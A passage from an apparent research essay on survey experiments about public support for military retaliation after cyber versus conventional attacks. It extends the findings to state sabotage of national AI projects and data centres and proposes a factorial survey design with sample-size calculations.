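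The experiment also tested a much larger difference in opinion than Kreps and Schneider's 13-point cyber gap (42 against 55 per cent). Public support in its scenario changed from under 25 per cent to over 75, and demonstrators were in the streets. If politicians respond in proportion, a 13-point change would have about a quarter of the effect of a 50-point change. If they mainly ask what the majority wants, the smaller change could matter more than that, because it crosses 50 per cent. The scenario's divided security establishment probably increased the effect too, because a minister whose advisers all agree has less reason to consult the polls.

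Public opinion can also influence policy through elections. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo asked Israeli and American citizens to choose between hypothetical parties or candidates, and found that security policy affected their choices as much as economic and religious policy did. Voters can therefore elect hawks or doves long before an attack. But these voters are choosing a general attitude to force, which has little to do with whether the next attack is cyber or conventional.

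Public opinion seems to influence military officers too, even though they do not face elections. In *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) found that public opposition made officers warier of recommending force to civilian leaders. Opinion could therefore narrow a president's choices through military advice, even before the president considers the polls.

Leaders can also influence public opinion. Maxey (2025) writes that public feeling at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq created a permissive environment for using force. Support later faded, but by then the government had acted. Maxey sees a greater problem in political elites misusing or bypassing public consent. Public tolerance for retaliation allows leaders to strike but doesn't force them to, and leaders who want to strike can try to build that tolerance. Public opinion probably constrains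 governments most when a large majority opposes retaliation.

### Which weaknesses affect the cyber gap

Survey experiments have well-known weaknesses, but a weakness that distorts the level of support need not distort the difference between hacking and bombing. If it adds b points to support after a bombing and h points after a hack, then

measured gap = true gap + (b − h).

If surveys overstated support for airstrikes by the same amount in both cases, the gap between the cases would still be accurate. For example, if the overstatement were 10 points, the true figures behind 42 and 55 per cent would be 32 and 45, and the gap would still be 13 points.

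How surveys present the alternatives to force probably affects mostly the overall level of support for retaliation, rather than the difference between cyber and conventional attacks. Hoffman, Agnew and colleagues found that people who read nothing about diplomacy supported military operations about as much as people who read that the alternatives were poor. People who read that diplomacy could work were less supportive. A vignette that moves straight from the attack to a question about airstrikes is therefore likely to exaggerate support for them, but it should do so after both bombings and hacks.

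When respondents skim the vignette, the gap in support for retaliation between cyber and conventional attacks looks smaller than it is. A respondent who misses whether the attackers were hackers or bombers will give the same answer either way. If a fifth of respondents miss this and the gap among the rest is 16 points, the survey will find a gap of about 13 points (0.8 × 16). This kind of inattention can't create a gap or reverse its direction.

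The lack of real stakes can greatly distort the level of support. Six per cent of Israelis were willing to escalate the fictional crisis between Green and Purple, the lowest share of the three publics. Yet just before the war of 2026, 53 per cent of Jewish Israelis supported joining the United States in an attack on Iran, according to polling reported in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel at War*. The questions were very different, and that war was not a response to a hack, but the contrast shows that an abstract scenario may reveal little about support for force in a real confrontation. Hypothetical stakes could also exaggerate the gap if respondents can't imagine how they would feel after a deadly hack, as Kreps and Schneider suspected.

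Surveys also leave out the adversary's response. Fear of a counterstrike should lower support for airstrikes after either kind of attack. But an adversary can also deny responsibility, and people may find the denial more believable after a hack because they can't see who carried it out. If so, the adversary's response lowers support more after a hack than after a conventional attack (h is larger than b), and the surveys understate the gap in support that would exist in a real dispute.

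Political leadership is the hardest omission to correct for. Experiments that leave leaders out measure opinion before leaders try to shape it. Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018), in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, conducted nearly 12,000 interviews and found that people's answers shifted when they learned what senior military leaders thought. Leaders probably have more influence after a hack than after a bombing, because bomb damage is visible, while most people depend on officials to tell them what a hack did, who was behind it and whether it counts as an act of war. A president who wanted to retaliate could close the gap in public support by describing the hack as an attack like any other, and one who wanted to avoid a fight could widen that gap by calling it a technical failure or espionage.

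Most of the samples are American, which limits where the results apply. The railway experiment by Shandler and colleagues found its widest overall gap in Israel, and in the Green and Purple crisis Russians were almost three times as likely as Israelis to want escalation. That national difference is larger than most effects of the means of attack. American surveys are therefore a poor guide to how Russians would react if the United States hacked their power grid, though they may be a reasonable guide to how Americans would react to a similar Russian attack.

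## What the findings imply for sabotage of a national AI project

If the survey results carry over to AI, secretly sabotaging a rival's AI project will provoke little public demand for military retaliation, while firing missiles at a data centre will provoke much more. It is harder to predict what people would want after a hack traced to its source or a bombing by an unknown attacker. These are extrapolations, because no published survey experiment seems to have asked people how their country should respond to an attack on an AI facility.

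### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will not let a rival win a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The winner might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it, and either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and they hope the threat of sabotage will deter states from trying. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

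Their escalation ladder begins with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders quietly degrade the training of an AI system. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants, then physical attacks on data centres, which they thought were probably unnecessary, and finally wider hostilities. They favoured cyberattacks partly because some leave few signs of intrusion and could disrupt a project with "minimal diplomatic fallout".

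The ladder is based on the covertness view, that hidden attacks provoke less than open ones, and the means-based view, that hacking provokes less than bombing. The surveys give both views some support. An explosion that nobody can trace has no obvious place on the ladder because it is physical but also hidden.

The closest existing experiment put participants in the attacker's position. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot with 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of the forum LessWrong. About half of them imagined being the American president when China achieved an AI breakthrough. The president's advisers unanimously recommended a military strike, and 38 per cent of these participants (about eight of 21) authorised it. With so few people, the true share among similar people could be anywhere from roughly 20 to 60 per cent. The pilot provides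 no evidence about what Chinese citizens would want after such a strike.

Researchers have run randomised surveys about data centres, but on questions other than retaliation. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor*, for example, tested which investments Americans would want from technology companies seeking their support.

### Four ways to sabotage a project

The following figures are assumptions that make the cases concrete. Real attacks could fall well outside them.

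| Attack | Deaths | Cost | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cyber operation that spoils training | None | Hundreds of millions of dollars in wasted computing | Doubtful, and months later if at all |
| Traced cyberattack that destroys hardware | None or a few | Billions | Nearly certain within weeks |
| Deniable physical sabotage | None or a few | Tens of millions to billions | Doubtful for months |
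| Open missile strike | A few to dozens | Billions | Certain at once |

Under all three views of retaliation, public support for retaliating would be lowest or close to lowest after the hidden cyber operation, because it kills nobody, uses software and is hard to trace. Support would be highest or close to highest after the missile strike. These two predictions are therefore fairly reliable whichever view is right.

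#### A training run that quietly fails

The public can't respond to sabotage until someone discovers it. If the story comes out later, the best guide is probably the SolarWinds hack, which also came to light late and did no physical damage. After that hack, Americans were as likely to prefer sanctions as an offensive response. In Kreps and Das's experiment, about 17 per cent supported airstrikes after a bank theft that officials had already blamed on Russia. Support should be lower when blame comes later and is less certain, so probably fewer than one in five people would support airstrikes over a spoiled training run. This prediction deserves moderate confidence because every relevant finding points the same way, although the scenarios differ.

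Training runs also go wrong by accident, and Hendrycks and colleagues noted that this unpredictability makes sabotage easier to hide. Suppose that out of 100 large runs, five disappoint by accident and one because of sabotage. The chance that a disappointing run was sabotaged is then about 17 per cent. To reach the 60 per cent threshold that Jardine, Porter and Shandler estimated, investigators would need evidence 7.5 times as likely to appear after sabotage as after an accident.

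Sabotage would be harder to pass off as an accident if states threatened it openly. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. But a public that has heard such threats may assume that sabotage is as common as accidents. Evidence only 1.5 times as likely after sabotage as after an accident would then make people 60 per cent sure that sabotage was the cause. A country whose training run failed because of a bug might therefore blame an innocent rival.

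#### Hackers destroy the chips

A traced cyberattack that overheats thousands of chips is closer to the attacks in the existing experiments. The culprit is known, the damage runs to billions of dollars and few people or none have died. Support for airstrikes should fall between the 17 per cent that Kreps and Das found after bank thefts and the 42 per cent that Kreps and Schneider found after a deadly hack, probably nearer the lower figure. Large majorities would support sanctions.

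The obvious response in kind is to hack the attacker's own AI project. Public support for this might depend on who owns the computers. Americans in the Chicago Council poll were much more willing to support hacking a government's systems than civilian infrastructure. A private company's data centre used to train a national AI system could count as either.

The choice of target within the ladder's "open cyberattack" rung also matters. Disabling the cooling system affects only the data centre, but disabling a nearby power plant could black out homes and hospitals. If patients died, support for airstrikes could rise sharply.

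#### A fire that nobody can trace

If covertness matters more than the means of attack, an untraced bombing of a data centre should draw less support for retaliation than a traced hack that does the same damage, but it should draw more if the means matter more. Hedgecock and Sukin's results favour the first prediction only weakly, because support also depends on how much doubt investigators still have about who was responsible.

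Using a proxy could shift the demand for punishment away from the sponsoring state, as it did among the West Point cadets. The response might also come from police rather than the military. After arsonists attacked a Starlink satellite station in Poland in September 2026, police in Turkey made 85 arrests, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*. Arrests are a natural response when saboteurs live in a country with a working police force, and they give the public someone to blame.

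A foreign saboteur in the United States could also be mistaken for a domestic one. The Soufan Center (2026) found that physical sabotage of data centres was the most common threat in online hostility to AI. Lawful opposition is also common. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 61 per cent of American adults opposed new data centres in their area. The experiments on attribution named a foreign suspect, so they may overstate how readily people would blame another country for an unexplained fire.

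#### Missiles

The missile strike should draw the most support for airstrikes, but the level is very uncertain. Kreps and Schneider found 55 per cent support after a conventional attack that killed thousands of Americans, whereas a night strike on a data centre might kill five. But a missile launched at the homeland by a rival power is an act of war in a way that a derailed train is not. Fear of nuclear war would reduce support. Support of anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent would be compatible with the experiments.

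Hendrycks and colleagues recommended building large data centres in remote places, so that an attack would not endanger cities. That would save lives, but deaths are much of the reason the public demands airstrikes in retaliation. Remote data centres could therefore make physical sabotage less politically risky for the attacker.

### Data centres under fire in 2026

States have now bombed data centres in wartime. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. The attacks disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Six months later, Amazon could not recover the data in one of its three Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas 2026,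 *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said that Amazon supported the American military, but people could still disagree about what Iran had intended. An Iranian news agency called the Bahrain strike deliberate, whereas RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributed the damage there to debris from a nearby strike. Attribution experiments vary how sure the government is about who attacked, but the public might also want to know whether the attacker meant to hit the target.

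More strikes followed. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). In October, drones reportedly damaged three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex (Ofonagoro, *Drone Strikes Hit Three Yandex Data Centers, Disrupting Digital Services*, 2026).

Many of the known responses to the Gulf strikes were defensive. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions, and analysts called for missile defences. By September the Emirates were considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that burying data centres would take years, cost a great deal and alarm rivals, who might see it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

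American or Israeli forces may also have responded in kind, reportedly hitting a data centre in Tehran in March, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. But the two sides were already bombing each other, so the strike might have happened anyway. Dennis Murphy, a researcher at Georgia Tech, pointed out in Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026) that Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates. It may have hit the data centres because they were large, fragile and undefended. These events are good evidence that states will attack data centres openly once a war has begun, but almost no evidence of how a country at peace would respond to such an attack.

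They do raise the question of whose public counts as the victim, which the experiments would have to settle first. The bombed buildings stood in the Emirates and Bahrain, belonged to an American company and served mostly local customers. AI projects may also be spread across countries. The Stargate campus planned for Abu Dhabi would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. Americans leaned slightly against retaliating for cyberattacks on Britain and Japan, so they might care much less about chips destroyed in the Gulf than in Texas.

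### Reasons the prediction could fail

The damage in these four cases is mostly invisible, but people in the surveys responded to deaths and, to a lesser extent, to money. A government that has lost a year in a race for superintelligence may think it has lost something far more important than $5 billion of chips, even if nobody died and the power stayed on. If leaders persuaded the public of this, support for retaliation could be much higher than after a bank theft of the same value. Otherwise, officials might want a harsher response than voters do.

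Some of the loss could become visible quickly, because destroying a leading AI project might lower the prices of American technology shares, which affect many people's savings. The American military also uses commercial data centres, including for AI that helps analyse intelligence. Respondents who learned that the target supported military operations might see the sabotage as an attack on the armed forces.

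Most of the survey evidence is American, but the public of the sabotaged country may be Chinese. Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, though they may still worry about nationalist anger. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. Washington called the bombing a mistake. Crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing, but China did not retaliate with force. China was much weaker then, so the case is a poor guide to what it would do after an attack on a project it considered vital.

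Secrecy matters most for the hidden cyber operation. The victim may prefer not to reveal how far its project had advanced or how the attackers got in. It could also describe a destroyed cooling system as a technical fault. Either choice would keep public opinion from influencing whether it retaliates.

Leaders may retaliate without any public pressure. If they believe that a rival will reach superintelligence within months, they have a strong reason to sabotage its project in return, and they can do so secretly. Low public support for airstrikes suggests that voters are unlikely to force a reluctant government into a war, but it doesn't guarantee that an attacker will escape punishment.

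### How views of AI could change the response

Many Americans might not regret the loss of a national AI project. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults by the polling centre AP-NORC, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that slightly fewer than half considered competition with China a highly important aim for AI policy. People who want AI to slow down and care little about beating China have less reason to support retaliation if sabotage ends their country's lead.

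People who fear AI may also think it is too powerful to leave to a rival. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. They expected people who saw greater risks in AI to be less supportive of these uses, but those people were slightly more supportive. On seven-point scales, each extra point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.45 for perceived benefit and 0.17 for hawkishness.

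Jungherr and colleagues suggested that some respondents worry about AI because it is powerful, and therefore want their own military to have it. Respondents who see large risks may also simply regard AI as important. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, and support for military AI differs from support for retaliation. Still, the finding makes it unsafe to assume that the 64 per cent would be indifferent to an attack.

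Even a strong effect of AI attitudes might not change overall support much. If the 64% of people who think AI is developing too fast were 10 points less supportive of airstrikes than everyone else, national support would be only 6.4 points lower (0.64 × 10) than if they held the same view as everyone else. The gap between support for hacking and support for airstrikes would change only if AI attitudes affected one more than the other.

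Party differences could matter more. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. If that made Democrats more likely to dismiss the loss, the parties might disagree about how serious the attack was. Such a disagreement could weaken support for punishment, as a lack of bipartisan backing did in Kreps and Das's experiment.

In Jungherr and colleagues' survey of nine countries, only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was among people within them. That gives some hope that American results would be informative about China. However, Chinese and American respondents could share similar views of military AI and still react very differently to an attack by the other country.

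### The missing experiment

A factorial experiment could separate the effect of the means of attack from the effect of how certain the attribution is. All respondents would read about a cooling failure at a data centre in their country, where a company is training the nation's most advanced AI system. In the scenario, the heat destroys $5 billion of chips and sets the project back a year, but nobody is hurt. After a two-week investigation, the government suspects China.

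Half of the respondents would read that hackers had shut down the pumps through their control software, and half that agents had disabled the pumps with explosives. Each of these groups would be split again, with half reading that the government was 95 per cent sure of China's guilt and half that it was 40 per cent sure. Percentages are better than phrases such as "almost certainly", which respondents in Kreps and Das's experiment may have overlooked. Explosives are better than missiles here because an untraceable missile is hard to believe. A fifth group could read about an open missile strike that did the same damage.

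The researchers should ask separately about sanctions, hacking the Chinese AI project, bombing a Chinese data centre and bombing a military base, because an average of the four could hide a firebreak. They should also ask respondents how likely they think it is that China was responsible, and whether they pictured deaths even though the text described none. They should ask about AI attitudes in an earlier survey, because reading an AI crisis scenario can change people's views. In the LessWrong pilot, those who read the scenario gave higher estimates of future US-China cooperation.

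To find a difference between two shares of support, p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The figure of 7.85 is based on the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, so the experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists.

| What the researchers want to detect | People needed |
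|---|---|
| A 13-point gap (42 against 55 per cent) | About 230 in each of two groups |
| A 5-point gap near 50 per cent | About 1,570 in each of two groups |
| A 10-point interaction | About 785 in each of four groups |
| A 5-point interaction | About 3,140 in each of four groups |

The gap in support for retaliation between hacking and explosives may depend on how sure the government is. For example, it might be 10 points when the government is 40 per cent sure and 5 points when it is 95 per cent sure. Detecting that 5-point change would take a sample of about 12,560 people, more than Jungherr and colleagues surveyed in nine countries.

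A sample of 3,140, with 785 people in each of the four groups, would be a reasonable start. The researchers could combine the two hacking groups and compare them with the two explosives groups. That would put 1,570 people on each side, enough to detect an average gap of 5 points and any interaction of 10 points or more. Showing that the gap is smaller than 5 points would take about 1,710 on each side.

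Testing whether attitudes to AI change the gap requires about as large a sample as testing the interaction. If 64 per cent of respondents think AI is moving too fast, the researchers would need about 13,600 people to detect a 5-point difference between that group's gap and everyone else's, or about 3,400 to detect a 10-point difference.

A Chinese version of the experiment would name the United States as the suspect and leave everything else the same. Respondents might hesitate to contradict their government's line on retaliation, so the levels of support would be hard to trust. The differences between groups would be more reliable if that hesitation affected responses to all versions of the story equally.
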